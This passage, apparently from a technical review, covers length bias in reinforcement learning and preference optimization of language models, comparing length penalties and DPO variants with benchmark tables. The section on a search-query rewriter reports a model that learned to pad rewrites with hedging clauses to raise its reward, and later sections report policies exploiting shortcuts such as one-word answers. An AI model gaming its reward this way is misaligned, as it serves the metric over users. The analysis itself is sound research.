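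Penalizing only correct answers doesn't always work. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining such a penalty with a reward for correctness often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the problem's difficulty. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tested a penalty of this kind from *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) at two strengths. The AIME score stayed at about 41, but the MATH500 score fell from 87.2 to 76.0 with the weaker penalty and to 60.5 with the stronger one. A likely reason is that on easy problems the answers in a group are often all correct, so only length distinguishes them and dividing by $\sigma$ again gives the penalty its full effect.

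*Side effects of length penalty in RL* used the same kind of penalty without dividing by $\sigma$, and accuracy on AIME problems again held up. But on a simple task, counting the spelling errors in a long text with one misspelled word, accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. In half of the failures, the model had checked whole paragraphs at a time instead of individual words. Asking it to work step by step made it check individual words again. The drop is only moderately strong evidence because it comes from about 100 attempts per model.

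A learned reward has no clear line between correct and incorrect, so it needs a different kind of condition. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$r' = r \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar\ell}$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the group's average length. With $\alpha = 0.33$, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. The extra length costs a response with a reward of 0.9 about 0.14, but costs one with a reward of 0.1 only about 0.015. A bad response therefore gains little from being short.

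Multiplying the reward by a length penalty requires the reward to be positive, because shrinking a negative reward would raise it for long responses. It also requires a meaningful zero, which Bradley–Terry scores don't have. The paper solves both problems by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt and applying the logistic function, which gives a value between 0 and 1. It chooses the largest $\alpha$ at which a top-scoring response of average length still almost always has a non-negative advantage.

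The table gives the results of training two chat models on a learned reward, with average tokens in parentheses.

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| GRPO with multiplicative penalty | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
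| GRPO with multiplicative penalty | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

The penalty removes most or all of the growth in length without lowering the score, even though judges tend to favor longer answers. The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which Fein and colleagues found to be biased against verbose correct answers in math. Training with it under ordinary GRPO still doubled the length of chat responses, so a reward model's bias on one kind of task may not predict its effect in training on another.

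The paper also argues that additive penalties are inherently flawed. In its experiments, these penalties quickly shortened responses and severely degraded performance at every strength tested, and a penalty from the reasoning model Kimi k1.5 made training collapse. But for correct answers, Kimi's formula is almost identical to the one in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, which reports no loss of accuracy. The rewards may explain the different results. Scores from a reward model usually vary within a group of 16 responses, while in mathematics every answer in a group may be wrong, so only length distinguishes them.

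### A search-query rewriter and its length cap

A cap on output length can also keep the reward from reflecting excess length. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that rewrites search queries on a short-video platform, using the last video the user watched as context. The platform's relevance model scores each rewrite against videos users clicked and videos they ignored, and the reward is mainly the ratio of the two scores. Training uses pairs of high- and low-scoring rewrites, and a cap stops generation at 30 tokens.

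During a pilot, the reward kept improving from week to week while rewrites got longer and the cap cut off more and more of them. Wen and colleagues found two causes. First, the model had learned to hedge by adding clauses that mentioned several things the user might have meant. Hedging raised the ratio because the relevance model slightly favors shared keywords, and clicked videos typically cover more of the possible meanings than ignored ones. Second, the relevance model received only the first 30 tokens, as it does in live search, so a rewrite that ran past the cap was scored on what remained, with no penalty for being incomplete.

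The fix multiplies the reward by two factors:

$$r' = r \cdot \min\!\left(\frac{25}{\ell},\,1\right)^{0.05} \cdot 0.98^{\,c}$$

where $c$ is 1 if the cap cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise. The first factor discourages hedging within the cap, and the second discourages running past it. Together they take less than 3% from a 30-token rewrite that was cut off. Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same week of data to measure the effect.

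| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 27.6 | 22.9 |
| Rewrites cut off by the cap | 82% | 38% |
| Reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |

The reward in the table includes the penalty, and its 1.3% rise is about what the smaller deductions alone would produce. The 5% rise in relevance to clicked videos is better evidence of improvement, because that score doesn't include the penalty. But relevance to ignored videos probably rose too, since the ratio between the two relevance scores hardly changed.

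The problem did not show up in the reward, so a new version of the rewriter now goes live only if its reward measures improve and its average length, cut-off rate and two other output measures stay within set limits. Over the next five months, these checks stopped 4 of 20 weekly updates, including 3 that would have passed a test based on reward alone.

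## Length control in direct preference optimization

The penalties in the previous section subtract from a separate reward, which direct preference optimization (DPO) does not have. But every policy trained with DPO implies a reward, and that reward can depend on length just as a learned one can.

### The implicit reward

The first section gave the optimal policy for a reward $r$ and a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

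$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when they are compared. The other term is the implicit reward, and putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

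A language model assigns probability one token at a time, so the implicit reward is a sum over the $\ell$ tokens of the response:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and every token in two responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 300, has a log ratio of 0.02. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and 0.6, so the model predicts that raters will choose the longer response 60% of the time, even though both responses have the same log ratio per token. If every log ratio were −0.02 instead, the model would predict that raters choose the longer response 40% of the time.

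At the exact minimum of the loss, the tokens' log ratios add up to the true reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. A longer response can reach the same total with smaller log ratios, so the sum doesn't force a length bias. In practice, though, training changes wording patterns that affect many tokens at once, and a longer response contains more of those tokens.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tested whether this matters apart from any bias in the labels. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. The chosen response was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. A 13-billion-parameter model trained with DPO averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks with the first set and 40.6 with the second. With the second set, its score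 for following formatting instructions fell to 6. Training on the second set with their own loss, SamPO, gave an average of 49.7. Since SamPO did much better on the same pairs, the DPO loss itself must have caused much of the drop.

Their explanation is less convincing. They argue that pairs with a longer chosen response get inflated rewards and therefore contribute more to training, but DPO weights each pair by the probability of the wrong choice under the current rewards. In the example, that weight is 0.40 if raters chose the longer response and 0.60 if they chose the shorter one. Any extra influence of pairs with a longer chosen response must therefore come from their larger number of chosen tokens. When the shorter response is chosen, each update raises the probability of 100 tokens and lowers that of 300, which may be why training on such pairs alone did so much harm.

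### A length penalty inside the loss

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fixed penalty used in online training. The policy should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \alpha\,\ell\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The optimal policy has the usual form, with the penalized reward in the exponent:

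$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha\,\ell}{\beta}\right)$$

Solving for the original reward, which is the one that explains the raters' choices, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \alpha\,\ell + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha(\ell_w-\ell_l)\big)\right]$$

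The new term penalizes length despite its plus sign. It works like ODIN's discarded length score, except that its size is fixed in advance. When the chosen response is longer, the term already explains part of the choice, so the policy has less to learn from it than when the chosen response is shorter. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) describes the same method as subtracting $\alpha\ell$ from the implicit reward, but putting that version directly into the loss would push the policy toward longer answers.

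In the toy case from the first section, raters chose the longer of two responses 60% of the time when the lengths differed by 100 tokens, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. Ordinary DPO fits this gap by multiplying the odds of the longer response by about 58. With $\alpha$ at 0.41 per 100 tokens, the length term accounts for the whole gap, so the policy keeps its starting odds.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, length-regularized DPO therefore produces the same policy as online training with the same fixed penalty. It also has the same problem of choosing $\alpha$. In practice the two can differ, because an online penalty applies to the lengths the policy currently produces, while the DPO penalty applies only to the lengths in the preference data.

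### Results of the length penalty

Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues and TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 for HH, 38 against 35 for TL;DR), but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The regularized policies stayed much closer to the starting model's length.

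In one HH comparison, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the answer length within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. The regularized policy improved steadily over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with about half the length and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

The reported improvement of up to 20% in win rate comes from comparing two policies of similar length, one trained with a weak KL penalty plus length regularization and the other kept short by a strong KL penalty. This is good evidence that penalizing length directly reduces quality less than holding the whole policy near its starting point, but it doesn't show an improvement over ordinary DPO with the same KL penalty. On TL;DR with the weakest KL penalty, adding length regularization lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45% or 44%,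 depending on the length penalty. Park and colleagues call the change on TL;DR statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this drop is significant. With 256 samples per policy, it is about 2.5 standard errors. Some of the drop may come from the GPT-4 judge's preference for longer answers.

In a smaller experiment with Microsoft's Phi-2, the penalty shortened answers from 276 tokens to 269 and left the MT-Bench score almost unchanged (6.50 against 6.48). *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* tried the penalty on Llama-2-70B for comparison. According to Lamparth and colleagues, outputs got shorter, but the length-controlled win rate was flat or lower and the MT-Bench score fell.

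### Length still predicts the implicit reward

Park and colleagues also measured how well length explained variation in implicit reward. On responses from the preference data, the relationship was weak, and a strong length penalty made it negative. On the policies' own samples, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in their main comparison. Lamparth and colleagues examined all 12 settings with a length penalty and found that length still explained 19% to 37% of the variance in 11 of them, equivalent to a correlation of roughly 0.44 to 0.61.

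One likely reason for the contrast is that the log ratio of the next token can be positive or negative on fixed text, but on text the policy samples, its expected value is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Implicit reward therefore tends to grow as the policy generates more tokens.

These percentages come from regressions over many prompts. The implicit reward leaves out $\beta\log Z(x)$, which differs between prompts, so some of the correlation may reflect which prompts get long answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) avoids this problem because it compares responses to the same prompt. It uses a trained policy's implicit reward to rank new responses and build further preference pairs. The winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Subtracting a length term from the implicit reward made the length differences much more even.

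Searching for responses with a high implicit reward also produces long ones. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment that used beam search, which keeps several partial answers and extends the most promising. With more than five beams, a DPO policy's TL;DR summaries became much longer. The length penalty therefore shortens ordinary samples but does not make the implicit reward safe to optimize further.

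### SimPO and the average token

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drop the reference model and score a response by its average log probability per token:

$$r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{\ell}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The loss also requires the chosen response to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_w) - r_{\mathrm{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)\right]$$

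SimPO scores a response by the policy's log probability divided by the response's length, rather than by a ratio to the starting model. Without the division, the score would be a sum of token log probabilities, which usually falls with every token. To make a long chosen response score higher than a short rejected one, training would have to inflate the probabilities of long sequences. Meng and colleagues report that removing the division produced longer answers of lower quality.

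They also wanted the training reward to match the measure that guides generation, which is roughly a response's average log probability per token. After DPO, the chosen response had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs.

Meng and colleagues describe SimPO's length exploitation as minimal. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 26.0% to 44.7% while answers shrank from 1,899 characters to 1,825. For Gemma-2-9B, the win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, but answers grew from 1,571 characters to 1,833, so dividing by length evidently doesn't prevent growth.

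### SamPO and equal-sized samples

SamPO keeps DPO's log ratios but uses the same number of tokens from each response. If the responses have 100 and 300 tokens, it uses all 100 from the first and a random 100 from the second. Lu and colleagues also tried a simpler version that averages each response's log ratios and multiplies both averages by the mean length of the two responses.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the tokens of the short response now have a log ratio of 0.03, while those of the long one still have 0.02.

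| Method | Short response (100 tokens) | Long response (300 tokens) | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all tokens | 0.30 | 0.60 | Long, by 0.30 |
| Average times mean length | 0.60 | 0.40 | Short, by 0.20 |
| SamPO, 100 tokens from each | 0.30 | 0.20 | Short, by 0.10 |

Averaged over random samples, SamPO's result is the shorter length times the difference between the two averages. It therefore favors the same response as averaging does, but its scale differs and sampling adds random noise. Lu and colleagues prefer sampling because it preserves the variation among tokens.

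They compared the methods on UltraFeedback, using AlpacaEval for the win rates.

| | Tülu 2 13B: LC / raw win rate | Tokens | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: LC / raw win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0% / 5.1% | 262 | 22.9% / 22.6% | 421 |
| DPO | 15.0% / 10.7% | 372 | 23.2% / 23.3% | 422 |
| Length-regularized DPO | 13.4% / 7.5% | 250 | 27.4% / 24.0% | 377 |
| Average times mean length | 14.5% / 9.2% | 283 | – | – |
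| SimPO | 7.8% / 5.2% | 336 | 31.3% / 26.8% | 375 |
| SamPO | 17.6% / 11.8% | 339 | 32.0% / 29.0% | 375 |

SamPO has the best win rates in this table, and it beats DPO on raw win rate with shorter answers, so a judge's preference for length can't explain the gain. But it doesn't control length strongly, since on Tülu it removed only 33 of the 110 tokens that DPO had added. SimPO's poor result on Tülu may be partly due to tuning, since Lu and colleagues kept almost all settings the same across methods and Meng and colleagues found tuning crucial.

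SimPO's most extreme result was on HH, where its answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO and 113 for SamPO. When the dataset's preferred response was "I'll give you the links," SimPO's policy wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, so the win rate did not reveal the problem. On TL;DR, SimPO won only 33% of comparisons, and some of its summaries were ungrammatical. SamPO won 66% there, but its summaries were longer than DPO's (70 tokens compared with 54).

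*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also changes how the likelihood enters the DPO loss, to separate a preference for verbosity from the information in a response. It reports that outputs became 10% to 40% shorter and performance improved, especially in reasoning.

### LMPO and a margin that depends on length

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, keep SimPO's average log probability but replace its fixed margin with one that varies from pair to pair. Their method, LMPO, first calculates a length-adjusted probability for each response:

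$$p(y\mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)}{\ell}\cdot\frac{\ell_w+\ell_l}{2\ell}\right)$$

The first factor is the average log probability per token. The second is the pair's mean length divided by the response's own length, which lowers $p$ for the shorter response and raises it for the longer one. The margin is

$$m = (1-p_w)\left(1-(p_w-p_l)^5\right)$$

LMPO then standardizes $m$ using its mean and standard deviation over training. The loss subtracts a multiple of the standardized value from the chosen response's lead. It also includes a separate constant as a fixed margin.

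If two responses of 100 and 300 tokens both have an average log probability of −0.5, their adjusted probabilities are 0.37 and 0.72. The margin before standardization is 0.64 if raters chose the short response and 0.28 if they chose the long one. The policy therefore has to favor the chosen response by more when it is the shorter one, and Park's correction works in the same direction. The length adjustment applies only to the margin, while the main reward is still SimPO's average log probability.

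The table gives length-controlled and raw win rates on AlpacaEval, with average length in characters in parentheses. "Base" models had only basic instruction training before preference optimization.

| | DPO | SimPO | LMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 15.1% / 12.5% (1,477) | 17.7% / 16.5% (1,803) | 20.9% / 14.9% (1,351) |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 26.8% / 24.9% (1,808) | 29.7% / 31.7% (2,350) | 29.8% / 28.0% (1,881) |
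| Llama-3-8B Base | 18.2% / 15.5% (1,585) | 21.6% / 20.0% (1,818) | 21.3% / 17.7% (1,601) |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 40.3% / 37.9% (1,883) | 43.9% / 39.0% (1,788) | 43.7% / 39.0% (1,791) |

LMPO roughly matches SimPO's length-controlled win rate in three of the four settings, with clearly shorter answers in two of them. Its lead on Mistral-7B Base depends on a weak SimPO run, since Meng and colleagues reported 21.5% for SimPO in that setting, slightly above LMPO's 20.9%. LMPO's length control also failed with Llama-3-8B Base on Arena-Hard, where its answers averaged 1,114 tokens against SimPO's 877. LMPO made its largest gain on that benchmark with the same model, winning 30.1% against SimPO's 26.9%, but these win rates were not corrected for length.

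### Separating out the effect of length normalization

Unlike DPO, SimPO divides by length, drops the reference model and adds a margin. Zhao and colleagues tested such changes one at a time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and divides each log ratio by the response's length. Their full method, RainbowPO, combines length normalization with a modified reference policy and a weight for each pair based on the reference model's uncertainty. They also tested RainbowPO without length normalization.

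| | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9% | 42.3% | 2,169 |
| DPO with length normalization | 44.3% | 42.4% | 1,942 |
| RainbowPO | 51.7% | 47.9% | 1,878 |
| RainbowPO without length normalization | 45.7% | 42.4% | 2,108 |

Adding length normalization to DPO alone shortened answers by 10% and raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.4 points without changing the raw win rate. Removing it from RainbowPO lowered the length-controlled win rate by 6.0 points and the raw win rate by 5.5, more than removing either of the other two components did. The benefit of normalization therefore depends on the other components used with it. Adding a fixed margin didn't help DPO, with or without normalization.

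Length-normalized methods still produced longer answers with more training. Between one epoch and three, average length rose from 1,989 to 2,284 characters for DPO, from 1,730 to 1,843 for SimPO and from 1,683 to 1,878 for RainbowPO. The three-epoch DPO and SimPO runs also used some retuned settings.

### Dividing by length is not removing length bias

Length normalization does not change the preference labels. If raters favor long answers, a policy can still learn the openings and level of detail that lead to long answers, because the tokens in them can have high average log ratios.

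Dividing by length can also penalize useful content. In the SamPO example, the short response has 100 tokens with a log ratio of 0.03 each. Adding a necessary step of 100 tokens at 0.02 each raises DPO's sum from 0.30 to 0.50 but lowers the average log ratio from 0.03 to 0.025. The average falls even though the step makes the answer more complete and its tokens are more likely under the policy than under the starting model.

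The ideal solution shows the problem more generally. If length-normalized DPO fits the true reward exactly, then $\frac{\beta}{\ell}\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = r(x,y) + c(x)$ for some constant $c$ that depends on the prompt. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{\ell\,\big(r(x,y)+c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

Length now multiplies the exponent. For two equally good responses of 100 and 300 tokens, with $r + c = 0.1$ and $\beta = 10$, training multiplies the probability of the shorter one by $e^1 \approx 2.7$ and that of the longer one by $e^3 \approx 20$. If $r + c$ were −0.1, it would divide the probabilities by the same factors. A perfectly fitted policy would therefore favor longer responses when $r + c$ is positive and shorter ones when it is negative, even if the true reward did not depend on length. Ordinary DPO, fitted perfectly to the same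 reward, would multiply both probabilities by the same factor.

### Which variants have lasted

Averaging over tokens has been the most durable idea. LMPO adopted it in 2025, and C2PO, a newer method included in Lamparth and colleagues' 2026 review of 30 bias corrections, also length-normalizes its implicit reward. This continued use doesn't show that averaging removes length bias, since C2PO targets stereotypes and other shortcuts.

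The review classifies length-regularized DPO as harmful in the TL;DR setting where the win rate fell, and as undetermined elsewhere. It also classifies SimPO, SamPO and LMPO as undetermined, because their experiments don't separate any gain in quality from the effects of their other changes. The win rates in this section all come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they can't establish which variant would work best on a 2026 model.

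## Stating the wanted length as an instruction

Length penalties, separate quality scores and the DPO variants all rely on an assumption about how long a good answer should be. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts don't make the right length clear. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences, a few paragraphs or several pages, depending on whether the user is listening to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop. Raters' average preference can't show which length a particular user wanted. The paper instead proposes stating the length in the prompt, for example as "300 words or less", and training the model to follow it.

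For such prompts, length becomes part of quality, so a reward that is uncorrelated with length would be wrong for them.

### Adding limits to preference pairs

The paper's method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), builds training data from ordinary preference pairs. It drops pairs whose responses differ by fewer than 10 words, then makes two copies of each remaining pair and adds a word limit before the prompt.

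In one copy, the limit is 10 words above the length of the longer response, so both responses comply and the original label stands. In the other, the limit is a random number between the two lengths. Only the shorter response complies, so it becomes the chosen one even if raters preferred the longer one.

| Original pair | Limit | Chosen in the new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen 200 words, rejected 120 | 210 | 200 words |
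| Chosen 200 words, rejected 120 | 160 | 120 words (reversed) |
| Chosen 120 words, rejected 200 | 210 | 120 words |
| Chosen 120 words, rejected 200 | 160 | 120 words |

The paper applied this to 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant and dropped 223. The chosen response was longer in 1,894 of the remaining pairs and shorter in 1,083. These pairs gave 5,954 new ones. The rule should reverse 1,894 labels, although the paper reports 1,083. LIFT-DPO then runs DPO on the original and new pairs together, so that the policy can handle prompts with and without a length limit.

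By these counts, the shorter response wins 68% of the new pairs. A policy could therefore do fairly well by giving a short answer whenever the prompt states a limit, regardless of the number.

### How violations count

To test the method, the paper added a word limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval instructions. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer is also the one the tested model has to beat. A response that exceeds the limit by even one word loses automatically. Otherwise, a GPT-4 judge compares the two answers without seeing the limit.

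Every violation counts as a loss, so dividing the win rate by the share of compliant responses gives the win rate among those responses, shown in the last column.

| Model | Violations | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
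| Llama-2-70B, DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13% |
| Llama-2-70B, length-regularized DPO | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14% |
| Llama-2-70B, LIFT-DPO | 7.1% | 13.6% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B, LIFT-DPO | 6.1% | 11.1% | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LIFT-DPO | 3.1% | 25.6% | 26% |

Llama-3-70B-Instruct beat GPT-4o on this benchmark because it stayed within the length limits more often. LIFT-DPO roughly tripled Llama-2-70B's win rate compared with ordinary DPO, but the win rate among compliant answers hardly changed. This suggests that LIFT-DPO mostly teaches the policy to stay within the limit, though the comparison isn't exact because the two policies complied on different prompts.

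When every limit was cut to a tenth of its original value, the Llama-2-70B LIFT-DPO policy still broke fewer than 10% of them, while the ordinary DPO policy broke nearly all.

The paper reports no loss of performance on AlpacaEval without length limits. Most of the results support this, but Llama-2-70B-Chat's length-controlled win rate was 20.5% with LIFT-DPO and 23.3% with ordinary DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's raw win rate was also lower with LIFT-DPO, at 22.7% compared with 25.8%.

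### Learning the limit and ignoring the question

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that reward models trained on such data overfit to length. They added minimum lengths ("150 words or more") to LIFT and called the result LIFT-plus. They then tested reward models for two abilities.

The quality test uses pairs that GPT-4o rewrote so that the better response is sometimes shorter and sometimes longer. Always choosing the longer response would score 50%. Twenty volunteers checked samples of these pairs and agreed with the labels 90.5% of the time. The length test uses two versions of the same response, only one of which meets the stated limit.

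Cai and colleagues trained separate reward models on the reversed pairs, on pairs that kept their original label, and on the original-label pairs with the question removed. All of them scored 85% to 95% on the length test, but only 50% to 63% on quality. Removing the question made little difference to the length scores, so a reward model can learn to check a length limit without learning anything about whether the response answers the question. Reversed labels can't fully explain the low scores on quality, because models trained on pairs with their original labels scored similarly.

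During training, accuracy on the length test rose quickly, while accuracy on the quality test rose slowly and started to fall once length accuracy had peaked. But the finished models' average quality score was less than one point below that of ordinary reward models, so these scores mostly show that the models failed to learn quality.

The damage is much clearer in policies trained with DPO on LIFT-plus data. Four such policies wrote answers averaging 7, 24, 35 and 107 words when given maximum limits that averaged 180 words. None of them won more than 3% of comparisons with its starting model. This is the shortcut we would expect from the 68% figure.

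The original LIFT-DPO policies did not collapse like this. Their answers under similar limits averaged 140 to 161 words. This may be because their training included repeated tests on prompts with and without limits and stopped when the combined win rate fell, whereas Cai and colleagues describe a fixed run of five epochs.

### Comparing prompts for the same response

Cai and colleagues propose a different comparison. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model compares two responses to one prompt, while their response-conditioned version compares two prompts for one response:

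$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid y) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y)\big)$$

This is the probability that response $y$ suits prompt $x_1$ better than prompt $x_2$. Each original pair gives two such comparisons. For the chosen response, the method adds a length instruction to the prompt that the response violates, so the response suits the original prompt better. For the rejected response, it adds a length instruction that the response satisfies, so the response suits the modified prompt better.

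If the chosen response has 200 words and the rejected one 120, the instruction "150 words or less" works for both. Writing $x_1'$ for the prompt with the violated instruction and $x_2'$ for the prompt with the satisfied one, the added loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x_1',y_w)\big) + \log\sigma\big(r(x_2',y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

The reward model, Rc-RM, trains on these comparisons and the original pairs. Unlike LIFT, the method never ranks a rejected response above a chosen one.

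Training requires both kinds of comparison. With only the first, the reward model learns to lower the score for any length instruction. With only the second, the score still doesn't depend on whether the response meets the limit. Leaving out either kind lowered accuracy to between 33% and 46% on the length test and to between 50% and 59% on the quality test.

It is less obvious why the method should reduce length bias. A bonus $b(\ell)$ for long responses appears on both sides of each new comparison and cancels, so the added loss can't penalize it, and training on the original pairs still encourages it. The benefit may come from making the reward model's scores depend more on the prompt. When Cai and colleagues replaced the prompts with unrelated ones or with the words "empty prompt", ordinary reward models still scored the same response higher in 85% to 92% of pairs.

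### The DPO variant

The same idea gives a version of DPO, called Rc-DPO. Its derivation treats the policy as choosing a prompt for a given response, so the implicit reward depends on $\pi(x\mid y)$. Language models don't provide this probability directly, but Bayes' rule gives $\pi(x\mid y) = \pi(x,y)/\pi(y)$. Both prompts in a comparison have the same response, so $\pi(y)$ cancels, leaving

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(x,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)}$$

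This replaces the usual implicit reward in the new comparisons. The joint probability equals $\pi(x)\,\pi(y\mid x)$, so training can also lower the loss by changing the probability the model assigns to the prompt's wording, which does not improve its answers.

### Results against ODIN and LIFT-plus

ODIN, which trains separate heads for length and quality, was the main comparison for the reward model. The PPO rows below show how often a small Qwen policy beat its starting model after training with the 7-billion-parameter reward models. Ties don't count as wins.

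| | Ordinary | ODIN | Rc-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality test, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Quality test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Quality test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |
| PPO: win rate | 40.3% | 45.0% | 49.3% |
| PPO: average length | 597 | 336 | 277 |

Across the six models in the main experiment, Rc-RM leads ODIN by 6 to 13 points on the quality test. But all of ODIN's unrounded scores could come from a test of 376 pairs, while most of Rc-RM's could come from a test of 312 pairs but not 376, so the two methods may have been scored on different versions of the test. In five further comparisons, where every score could come from a test of 312 pairs, Rc-RM's lead ranges from 0.3 points (a single pair) to 6.4. Rc-RM is probably better than ODIN on this test, but by less than the main results suggest.

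The PPO win rates also favor Rc-RM somewhat, because the GPT-4o judge had instructions to reward conciseness and Rc-RM's policy wrote the shortest answers.

Rc-DPO clearly avoids the collapse. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with maximum limits.

| | Within the limit | Average words | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 87.7% | 150 | 43.9% |
| LIFT-plus | 100% | 35 | 1.0% |
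| Rc-DPO | 100% | 90 | 64.7% |

Without a length instruction, Rc-DPO won 64.3% of the time, compared with 42.5% for ordinary DPO and 42.6% for length-regularized DPO. The judge's preference for conciseness can't easily explain this, since length-regularized DPO's answers were only slightly longer than Rc-DPO's (216 words against 205).

### Verbosity labels and settings

Users can also ask for a level of detail instead of a number of words. An early method, *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023), trains a language model to respond to numerical labels. It first trains a separate model to rate responses from 0 to 9 on attributes such as quality, humor and toxicity. This rating model labels a larger dataset, and the language model learns to write each response given its prompt and labels. The language model then writes new responses with the quality label set to 9, the rating model labels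 them, and the language model is trained further on the result.

SteerLM originally had no verbosity label. *HelpSteer* (2023) added one by retraining SteerLM with NVIDIA's human ratings, which run from 0 to 4. In principle, the model can then learn from a good long answer without learning to write long answers in general, because the label accounts for the length. This works less well if the training data contain few answers that are both excellent and short.

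The model's responses may also fail to match the requested attributes. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original training doesn't enforce this match. The paper's revised training samples several responses to each prompt and trains the model toward those that better match the requested values.

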